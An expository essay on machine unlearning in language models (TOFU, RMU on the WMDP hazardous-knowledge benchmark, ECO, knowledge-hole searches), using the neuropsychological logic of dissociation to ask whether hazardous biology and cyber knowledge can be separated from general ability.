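# What the side effects of unlearning show about separable abilities in language models

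## Unlearning as a selective lesion

Machine unlearning methods change a trained language model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject, while leaving the rest of its behaviour as unchanged as possible. Developers may want to delete private data when a person demands it, for example, or to release a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Researchers can also use unlearning to study how a model's abilities are organised. Much of what psychologists know about the organisation of human memory and reading comes from people with brain injuries, whose doctors recorded which abilities they lost and which they kept. An unlearning experiment produces a similar record for a language model, except that the researcher targets a subject rather than a location in the model.

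A record of unlearning's side effects might settle whether a model's abilities are separable. If a model can lose its knowledge of hazardous biology and still reason as well as before, that knowledge can be removed with little damage, but if the two are bound together, every removal will also weaken the model's reasoning.

### Why comparing models is not enough

Models that know more biology also tend to reason better. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of which safety benchmarks merely track general ability, compared models' general capability scores with their results on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For the biology questions, the correlation was −87.5%. It is negative because models scored higher for knowing less, so weapons-related knowledge and general ability rose together.

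Those models date from 2024, and no newer figure for biology exists in the same form, but later studies found the same tendency across subjects. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Two older studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

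The correlation between biology and reasoning scores across models doesn't establish that the two abilities run on the same machinery, because each data point is a whole model, and models differ in size, training data and age. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Similarly, a model trained on more text with more computing power will learn more virology and more algebra even if it stores them in entirely separate places. The biology scores in *Safetywashing* correlated slightly more strongly with training compute (−91.1%) than with general capability. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variance of the leading factor. Correcting for date took only 14.9 percentage points off that factor's 74.5% share of the common variance, but the remaining share could still come from other shared causes.

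A weak correlation across models doesn't show that two abilities are separate, either. Both could depend on the same mechanism in every model and still hardly correlate, if the models hardly differed in that mechanism. To learn how one model works internally, a researcher has to study that model alone, damage one of its abilities and see what happens to the others.

### How unlearning changes a model

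A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. Its *activations* are the temporary values it computes from the weights and the input text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and *fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller set of texts after the main training ends.

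Unlearning uses two collections of text. The *forget set* represents the knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* helps preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, then fine-tuned two small models on 20 questions and answers about each one. They then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and remember the others. Because the authors were invented, the models could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

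The simplest method is *gradient ascent*, which is training in reverse: it nudges the weights so that loss on the forget set goes up. Most methods add a counterweight and look for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \; L_{\text{retain}}(w) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(w).$$

The first term rewards good prediction on the retain set, and the second rewards bad prediction on the forget set, weighted by $\lambda$, which Maini and colleagues set to 1. Loss has no upper limit, so the model can keep lowering the probability of the correct tokens in the forget set until the second term outweighs the first and ruins the model. In the TOFU experiments this often happened quickly. After two passes through the forget set, some models produced gibberish on every test, even with retain data in the objective. One of them, when asked about an invented author's plans, began a plausible sentence about a book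 series and then repeated the word "running". *Negative preference optimisation*, a common successor, replaces the forget term with one that levels off, so its effect weakens once the model gives the forget text a much lower probability than the original model did.

Other methods leave the output alone and work on activations. RMU, the standard method for hazardous knowledge, scrambles them when forget-set text comes in.

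### The logic of dissociation

Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when damage impairs one ability and spares another. A famous case is the patient HM, who lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts that HM could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This could be because the two kinds of memory are separate systems. It could also be because long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something extra, which the surgery removed, or because one of the tasks is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a bad knee who can walk normally but can't run, which doesn't show that walking makes no use of the knee.

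In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy, which was to look for the opposite case as well. For memory, this was a man known as KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal rate. When a colleague first described KF to the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, he called the case "theoretically impossible", because the leading theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM and KF together form a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs A but spares B and another does the reverse. Neither a difference in task difficulty nor a one-way dependence between the abilities explains both patients.

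The definition needs care because damage to a single system can look like a double dissociation, as Shallice showed in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource. Mild damage to it leaves patient A with 85% on task I and 70% on task II, while severe damage leaves patient B with 20% and 40%. A does better on task I than on task II and B does the reverse, but B is worse at both, and the pattern can arise because the two scores fall at different rates as the resource shrinks. Shallice called such patterns *resource artefacts*. His stricter test compares the patients with each other and requires A to beat B on task I and B to beat A on task II. One shared resource cannot produce that result, provided more of it never makes a score worse, because A would need to have both more and less of it than B. Likewise, a researcher who unlearns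 biology in one copy of a model and history in another has to compare the two copies on each subject, since the gap between subjects within each copy could come from the amount of unlearning alone.

Passing the stricter test does not prove that there are separate modules. Shallice's own counter-example was blindness in patches of the visual field. One patient sees well at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, while another shows the reverse, even though both have damage to one continuous map.

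In 1995 David Plaut showed that an artificial network can produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words without having a part reserved for either. His network turned a word's spelling into its meaning and then its sound, using all its connections for both kinds of word. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections leading inward from the spelling units badly hurt abstract words and relatively spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections in a feedback loop that refined the network's first guess at a meaning hurt concrete words more. Concrete words depended more on the loop because they had more features of meaning. Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network, with two layers of connections, by making 100 damaged copies. Random damage to the same layer, the one from spelling to meaning, left some copies worse on abstract words and others worse on concrete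 words. Their criterion was loose, since it counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word than the other, however badly it did on both.

Bullinaria (2005) disputes this conclusion in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, arguing that very small networks give misleading results because a single unit can act as a module. When he and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones. He accepts Plaut's result and thinks the dispute is over what to call a module, since the two damage sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word.

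His simulations also suggest a problem for unlearning that has little to do with that dispute. What a network learned first and best survived the most damage. Regular patterns outlasted exceptions and frequent items outlasted rare ones, but exceptions outlasted regular items when they appeared twenty times as often in training. Large language models are unlikely to suffer from the small-network problem, but they may well lose abilities in the same order. If so, indiscriminate damage would remove knowledge of obscure virology and leave everyday English, even without a boundary between the two in the model.

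Davies treats a dissociation as ordinary evidence, which shifts support between theories without proving any of them. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general way to identify modules, but adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. Unlearning studies should aim for about this level of support. If a model really loses its knowledge of virology and reasons exactly as before, that is strong evidence against the theory that its reasoning depends on that knowledge, even if much else remains open.

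### Where unlearning differs from a brain lesion

Lesion studies are in some respects easier to interpret in a language model than in a human patient. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) identifies differences between people before their injuries as one thing that can mislead investigators. A researcher working with a model can keep the undamaged original and lesion identical copies of it as often as the budget allows.

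The comparison with a lesion is imperfect because unlearning, unlike a stroke, optimises an objective, and the retain term in the formula above penalises lost performance on the retain set. Unlearning is more like surgery on a patient who is awake and talking, whose speech survives partly because the surgeon changes course at every slip of the tongue. Successful unlearning shows that some change to the weights lowers one ability while preserving another, but not that the two were separate in the original model, since training may have rebuilt the spared ability along the way.

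Abilities that neither set covers are therefore more informative to test. Maini and colleagues ran two such tests, on real authors and on general facts about the world. As one of their models, Llama-2-7B, unlearned ten invented authors, its answers about real authors got worse, but its answers about world facts hardly changed. The collateral damage (loss outside the target) was steepest for the other invented authors, who were in the retain set. Damage that persists even though the objective is meant to prevent it is better evidence of *entanglement* (shared representations, pathways or weights) than damage nobody tried to prevent. It is still not conclusive, because the method used only one retained example for every forgotten one to save computing time, and a more thorough method might have prevented more of the damage.

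The strength of unlearning depends on the weight $\lambda$, the size of each training step and the number of steps. Researchers usually choose a strength at which general scores hold, often measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. An intact MMLU score is then weak evidence that unlearning spares general ability, because the model was chosen for having one. A neurologist who admitted only patients with normal IQ scores to a study would have the same problem in concluding that the injury spares intelligence. Choosing a model this way can also hide the trade-off between forgetting and general ability, as TOFU shows. When models had only two authors to forget, their general usefulness looked stable, but a statistical test could still easily tell them from models that had never seen those authors. With larger forget sets, the models that passed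 the test had become unusable. A curve of forgetting against general ability, measured at many strengths, is therefore far more informative than the single point a developer would release.

Collateral damage should also be discounted, because it can come from the imprecision of the unlearning method. Forget-set text about viruses includes grammar, common words and ordinary facts, and gradient ascent raises the loss on all of it. If a model becomes incoherent after losing its virology, that doesn't show that language depends on virology.

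Finally, unlearning may hide knowledge rather than destroy it. Neuropsychologists usually assume that brain damage can delete or impair a component but cannot add one. Davies calls this the subtractivity assumption and counts it among the foundations of the field. Fine-tuning can violate it by adding something new, such as a small adjustment that diverts activations whenever a forbidden subject comes up, while leaving the old knowledge in place. This is usually called *suppression*, where the information is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output, as opposed to *removal*, where it is no longer in the weights. If knowledge of biology is only suppressed, we can infer little from intact reasoning about whether reasoning depends on that knowledge, because the mechanisms for biology may still be active.

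### What counts as unlearning

Researchers disagree about whether suppression should be called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for producing a model that is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without an exactly specified part of the training data. They would call most work on hazardous knowledge suppression or obfuscation, since nobody has listed the training texts from which the model learned virology. They are concerned more with evidence than with vocabulary. If the test is whether the model fails to answer, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though paraphrased questions, a little further fine-tuning or storing the weights at lower precision may bring the answers back.

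Yoon and colleagues also consider objections to their position. Many deployers care only that users cannot get the information out. Retraining a large model to obtain the reference is often prohibitively expensive, and the retrained model may still answer the question because the same fact appeared elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues grant most of this, but reply that non-disclosure is a worthwhile goal with its own name, and that retraining remains the standard even when it is expensive. They would accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with a stated guarantee. Most papers on language models now use "unlearning" in the broad sense, which does no harm as long as readers ask in each case what happened to the information.

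They also argue that faithful unlearning can require a model to lose some general ability. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without those solutions would lack the improvement, so faithful unlearning has to remove it too, and a method designed to preserve it isn't faithful unlearning. Similarly, if learning virology helped a model learn to reason, unlearning virology should make it reason somewhat worse, but the retain term trains the model to keep that ability.

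A model may need certain knowledge to acquire an ability but not to use it afterwards. Davies makes a similar point about theories of reading, noting that two pathways can operate independently even if each depends on the other during learning. Damaging a finished model can therefore show whether an ability uses the knowledge now, but testing whether the model needed it to acquire the ability requires training a model without it.

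The table describes how much each possible result of an unlearning experiment on a finished model would show, with virology as the target. "Adjacent knowledge" means harmless knowledge close to the target, such as the material in an introductory course on viruses. The last result can occur with any of the others.

| Outcome | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Target lost, all else spared | Some change to the weights stops the target from showing and keeps the tested abilities | That the original model kept them apart, or that the target knowledge has left the weights |
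| Adjacent knowledge lost too | This method, at this dose and with this retain set, does not separate the two | That no method could; the retain set may have contained nothing on the adjacent subject |
| Everything lost | The dose was too strong or the method too blunt | That reasoning or language depends on the target |
| Target recoverable, faster or more fully than new learning would explain | Suppression, at least in part: some of the information stayed in the weights | Whether the spared abilities would survive real removal |

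## Removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with RMU

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, unlearned two of its three subjects in three open models, and measured what else changed. Most later studies of hazardous knowledge have copied this experiment. The models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but researchers still use the same set-up. For example, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests its method on Zephyr-7B with the same questions and uses MMLU to check that the model keeps its general knowledge.

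### The WMDP questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, for a total of 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A test that asked directly how to build a weapon would have to include the answer, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues picture biology as a scale that runs from harmless facts every student learns, such as what mitochondria do, to instructions for making a weapon. WMDP-Bio tests the expert-level virology in between, on the theory that a model without it would not reach the instructions.

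RMU also lowered Zephyr's score on 122 biology questions that were left out of the published test because reviewers considered them too sensitive. Zephyr did about as well on these as on the public questions before unlearning, and about as badly afterwards.

Every question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The score depends only on which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model can do well without being able to write a sentence.

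### How RMU works

A language model processes every token through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations from the layer before. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one fairly early layer, while other text produces the same activations as before.

Before training starts, the researchers draw a random direction $u$, which is a vector of length 1 with one entry for each of the layer's activations. It stays fixed from then on. The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a multiple of this direction:

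$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert a_w(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $|x_f|$ is its number of tokens, and $a_w(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at the chosen layer when the model has weights $w$. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector. If training reduced this loss to zero, every token of every hazardous text would produce the same activations at that layer, so later layers could not distinguish one sentence about viruses from another.

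The retain loss measures how far the activations on ordinary text $x_r$ have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are $w_0$:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x_r|}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert a_w(t) - a_{w_0}(t) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight given to preservation. RMU's forget loss cannot go below zero, unlike the forget term in gradient ascent, so its gradient shrinks as the activations approach their target.

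RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within those layers, it changes only the parts that process each token separately, where Li and colleagues expected the model's knowledge to be. They chose layer 7 of Zephyr's 32 layers, so 29 layers did not change.

The team changed its explanation of the method between releases. The first version, CUT, compared the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some hazardous topic and one telling it that it was an expert, then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the novice's direction. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the effect came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore uses a random direction, which works just as well. This means CUT's success doesn't show that the models contained a single direction running from expert to novice. In Yi, the activations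 on hazardous text became very large after about 200 training steps, presumably far outside the range that the later layers could process.

The output of an unlearned model fits this account. Li and colleagues took one question from each subject and searched automatically for prompts that would make Yi answer it. The original model answered within 50 steps of the search. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, in one case little more than the word "more" repeated. A model that had never been trained on the subject would more likely have given a fluent wrong answer.

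The researchers built the biology forget set from the scientific papers they had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that another language model rated as highly relevant. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training alternated between biology and cybersecurity, so each model lost knowledge of both subjects.

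### What the models lost

The table gives the scores Li and colleagues published. They are percentages, except for MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's conversation from 1 to 10. SCRUB, SSD and LLMU are older unlearning methods the team tried on Zephyr for comparison.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
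| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

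Guessing earns 25%, so the raw scores understate the removal. Zephyr's biology score fell from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, a loss of 84%. Its above-chance score fell by 83% on cybersecurity and 3% on MMLU. Yi lost 89% on biology and 4% on MMLU, and Mixtral lost 82% and 3%.

None of the older methods came close to RMU. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers, lowered Zephyr's above-chance score by 11% on biology and 40% on MMLU, so it harmed general knowledge more than its target. RMU shows that a model can lose hazardous biology without losing most of what it knows, though LLMU's results alone might have suggested otherwise. This is a good reason to doubt that abilities are inseparable just because another method fails to separate them.

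SSD's failure may be more informative about the model, because SSD is the closest of these methods to a literal lesion. It shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. If Zephyr's hazardous knowledge were stored in separate weights, SSD should have been able to find them and leave the rest alone. Instead it removed 35% of the above-chance score on biology and 53% on MMLU, and lowered the chemistry score by 12 points. This is only weak evidence that the weights have several uses, because SSD was designed for image classifiers and may estimate the importance of weights badly in a language model.

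Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss the loss of conversational ability. After LLMU, Zephyr had the lowest possible conversation grade on MT-Bench but still scored 44.7% on MMLU. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere, left Zephyr with 51.2% on MMLU and an MT-Bench grade of 1.43. In the first release of the paper, a SCRUB run with a similar MMLU score, 53.7%, had a grade of 7.09.

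The researchers searched over layers, lengths of training and values of $\alpha$ for RMU and kept settings that preserved general knowledge. This favored high MMLU scores, but the search could find a selective removal only if one existed. They also searched over settings for the other three methods, and no setting gave a comparable result.

On a small scale, the three original models also show the correlation between biology and general ability that *Safetywashing* found across many models. Zephyr had the lowest score on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU, and Yi had the highest on both. RMU narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest biology scores from 11.6 points to 3.3, leaving all three models between 30.7% and 34.0%, with Yi now the lowest. The MMLU gap narrowed only from 14.5 points to 13.5, with scores still ranging from 57.1% to 70.6%.

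This comparison covers only three models. Their convergence on biology is unsurprising, since models that can only guess on a four-choice test all score about 25%. Their MMLU scores could have converged too, but they hardly changed. Yi's advantage over Zephyr on MMLU therefore doesn't require the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology. It could still depend on some of the computation that produced those answers, if RMU only blocks access to it.

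### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The results look less selective in the MMLU subjects closest to the two targets.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

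The models mostly kept their scores in college biology and college computer science. Each computing subject has only 100 questions, so Mixtral's improvement in computer science is only three questions and probably noise. The drops in virology and computer security are far too large to be noise. Zephyr and Yi fell to about chance on virology, even though MMLU's virology questions cover ordinary textbook material, and Yi lost 38 points on computer security.

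These losses barely change the average. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a 20-point fall in one of them lowers the average by 20/57, or 0.35 points. Zephyr could have forgotten everything it knew about computer security and lost only 0.7 points. Under equal weighting, the four subjects in the table account for 0.92 of the 1.0 points that Zephyr did lose. Some researchers instead pool all the questions, which gives small subjects even less weight. *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning through instructions in the prompt, does this. Computer security has 100 of roughly 14,000 questions, so a 20-point fall there lowers the pooled score by 0.14 points. Even separate subject scores can miss damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes an RMU model that failed a harmless question about how virology relates to other sciences.

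The fall in virology doesn't show that a model must lose textbook virology along with the hazardous kind, because nothing in RMU's objective protected the textbook kind. The retain set was general Wikipedia articles, which contain little of it. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers and computing texts to use as retain sets, but they found that removal worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. With similar texts, the model tended to relearn what it was meant to lose. They give no figures for this, but it may be the best sign of entanglement in the experiment, since it suggests that training to preserve harmless biology also preserved some of the hazardous biology.

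They also recorded Yi's activations on those unused biology papers and found them about as large as in the original model. RMU had therefore affected only part of biology and left most of it intact. It is harder to tell exactly where the affected part ended, because the researchers had excluded papers that contained keywords from the hazardous topics, which left the borderline cases out of the collection.

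Results on the cybersecurity questions also suggest that RMU affects whole topics rather than particular facts. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for longer words from the correct answer to each WMDP question. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. If RMU had reduced Zephyr to guessing on the cybersecurity questions with a match and left the others unaffected, Zephyr should have scored about 35%. It scored 28.2%, so it must also have lost answers that the forget set did not contain. A method that works this way would probably damage knowledge of textbook virology too.

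Chemistry serves as a control because it was deliberately left out of the forget set. After RMU, Zephyr's score on WMDP-Chem did not change, while Mixtral's fell by half a point and Yi's by about three points. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found a similar pattern when Zephyr had to produce text instead of choosing a letter. It divided the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model write it, so lower values mean that the knowledge is harder to extract. RMU lowered the median for biology from 2.50 to 1.25 and left chemistry close to its original level. Negative preference optimisation tended to make chemistry harder to extract as well, and when it targeted only cybersecurity, the median for biology still fell to 2.00. Much of the damage to untargeted subjects therefore depends on the method and can't be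 a fixed property of the model.

### Economics, law and physics

Li and colleagues chose their targets partly to avoid collateral damage. They didn't unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the reduction in risk would justify the loss of general ability. Of their two targets, they considered biology more suitable than cybersecurity, since defenders need most of the same cybersecurity knowledge as attackers, whereas a model can probably do without the history of bioweapons programmes. The main results therefore come from subjects that the researchers expected in advance to be comparatively easy to separate.

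The aim of a smaller, more demanding experiment was to remove Zephyr's knowledge of one academic subject while keeping its knowledge of a closely related one. The forget set consisted of passages from openly licensed textbooks.

| Subject to remove | Score | Subject to keep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
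| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |

Econometrics fell by only 4.4 points, or five questions out of 114. Jurisprudence, the theory of law, lost 74% of its above-chance score, not much less than the 91% that law lost. The most likely reason is that the law textbooks in the forget set discuss legal theory, so the researchers were removing jurisprudence directly while trying to keep it.

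That explanation works less well for mathematics, because the researchers had removed most of the equations and exercises from the physics textbooks. Zephyr's mathematics score fell by 5.4 points. The researchers describe this change as small, but Zephyr was already poor at mathematics, and the fall was 56% of its margin over guessing. It comes to about 20 questions out of 370, which is too few to be confident that the fall was real. If it was, it would be more interesting than the fall in jurisprudence, because it would suggest that Zephyr used some of the same mechanisms for physics and mathematics.

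Each of these removals used a separate copy of Zephyr, as a double dissociation requires. For each copy, Li and colleagues report only the scores on the target subject and the related subject, and the MMLU average. Shallice's stricter test would also require the physics score of the copy with law removed and the law score of the copy with physics removed.

### ECO: selective behaviour with the weights untouched

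Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, got cleaner results than RMU on all of these tests without changing the language model. In their method, ECO, a separate, much smaller model that they trained as a classifier estimates whether each prompt belongs to the forbidden subject. If it does, ECO adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the language model. Other prompts go through unchanged. Adding noise to just the first number in each vector is enough to garble the question so that the model can only guess.

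Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise on Zephyr, using 100 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written, and then used the same strength for every other model. Zephyr's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 64.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. The biology scores of four larger models, the largest with 236 billion weights, fell to between 23% and 27%, and none lost even a tenth of a point on MMLU. ECO also brought Zephyr down to 26.5% on chemistry, which Li and colleagues had thought would do too much harm to remove.

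The classifier did equally well on the academic subjects. Zephyr's law score fell from 45.0% to 24.5% while jurisprudence stayed at 74.1%, and scores in econometrics and mathematics did not fall. Law and jurisprudence are perfectly dissociated in the model's behaviour, but the model still contains all of its knowledge of law. The difference the classifier found between the two sets of questions may not match any difference in how Zephyr stores the answers.

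Unlearning a subject can lower scores on other subjects, but so can a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues instructed the models not to give correct answers to questions on the forbidden subjects. Yi's biology score fell from 76.2% to 43.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 72.8% to 61.0%. The MMLU drop doesn't show that Yi's general knowledge depends on hazardous biology, because Yi was applying the instruction too broadly. RMU's damage to virology could likewise come from a block that is too broad.

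ECO's classifier separated WMDP questions from MMLU questions well enough to leave the average MMLU score intact, so hazardous and textbook virology questions probably differ in ways that a small model can detect. RMU's damage to textbook virology was therefore not inevitable, although the classifier may have relied more on the questions' style than on their content.

Unlike ECO, RMU changes the model's weights, but only a few of them. Anything that Zephyr's other 29 layers store about viruses is still there, whether or not the model can use it. The Center for AI Safety wrote in an announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". In the paper, Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially, because simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations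 could barely recover the right answers. But when they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score came back.

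## Searching for losses that standard benchmarks miss

The damage that RMU did to textbook virology came to light only because virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects. A fixed benchmark can't reveal the loss of anything it doesn't ask about. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* therefore went looking for harmless questions that unlearned models answer badly. It defines a *knowledge hole* as a question that meets four conditions:

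1. It is clear and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

The last condition is there to separate collateral damage from the forgetting that the developer intended.

### Two ways of finding knowledge holes

The simpler way starts from keywords. For RMU, the researchers sampled 200 texts from the biology forget set and had a language model write five general-knowledge questions about terms in each. GPT-4o mini then discarded malformed questions and those answerable from the sampled texts, which left 105 of the 1,000. Probably so few remained because the forget set consists of scientific papers, which contain a lot of ordinary biology. The filter is too strict in that it excludes harmless facts that appear in the sampled papers, even though nobody wanted the model to lose them. It may also be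 too lenient, since RMU training used the whole collection, not just the 200 sampled texts.

The other way uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A separate model, Llama-2-7B, wrote questions based on the keyword questions and on 800 more about topics from Wikipedia. The unlearned model answered them, and a language model acting as judge gave each question $q$ and response $r$ a reward:

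$$J(q,r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question}\\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish}\\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. The question writer also earned a bonus for variety. The researchers kept every question that earned the full 10 points. RMU had 1,627 such questions. Of these, 359 passed the filter, and 75 remained after a further selection for variety.

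GPT-4o mini then graded the answers to both sets from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that got the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Keyword questions | Searched questions | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% of 105 | 98.7% of 75 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| LLMU | 38.5% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
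| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% of 161 | 89.4% of 350 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 31.7% of 161 | 82.3% of 300 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

The original models never got the lowest grade on the keyword questions, and got it on at most 1% of the searched ones. RMU's row isn't comparable with the others because it comes from the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, whereas the other three methods were used to make Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn 50 harmful exchanges about drugs, weapons and similar subjects. The retain set for those three was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which does little to protect knowledge of chemistry or medicine. Standard benchmarks also detected some of the damage from these three methods, since scores on MT-Bench, the graded conversation test, fell by between 10% and 24%.

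### How common the failures are

The researchers kept only questions that had already produced gibberish from the unlearned Zephyr, so almost all of them were bound to fail again, and the 98.7% figure doesn't estimate how often the model fails in general. The search does show that such questions exist and that the original model answered them well, with an average grade of 7.7. The researchers don't report running the same search on the original model, which would have shown how many bad answers this kind of search can find in any model of this size.

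The 45.7% is closer to a failure rate, because the keyword questions weren't selected for failure. But the questions are an unusual group, all about technical terms from papers that Li and colleagues chose for their closeness to hazardous biology.

For RMU, the search ended with 75 questions, nearly all about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, even though many of its starting questions came from Wikipedia and it earned a bonus for variety. For the other three methods, it found failures on cooking, folklore, history and personal development. The search may have missed damage from RMU elsewhere, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever earns rewards most easily. But it was designed to find collateral damage, and it found little far from the target, which supports the view that RMU's effects are fairly local.

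Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for side effects without favouring failures. The original and altered models answer the same prompts, and another language model reads pairs of answers and describes how they differ. A judge then uses this description to guess which model wrote each answer in a new set. A description counts only if the guesses beat chance by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. When Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden persona, at least one description identified it in every run, so the method can detect a broad difference.

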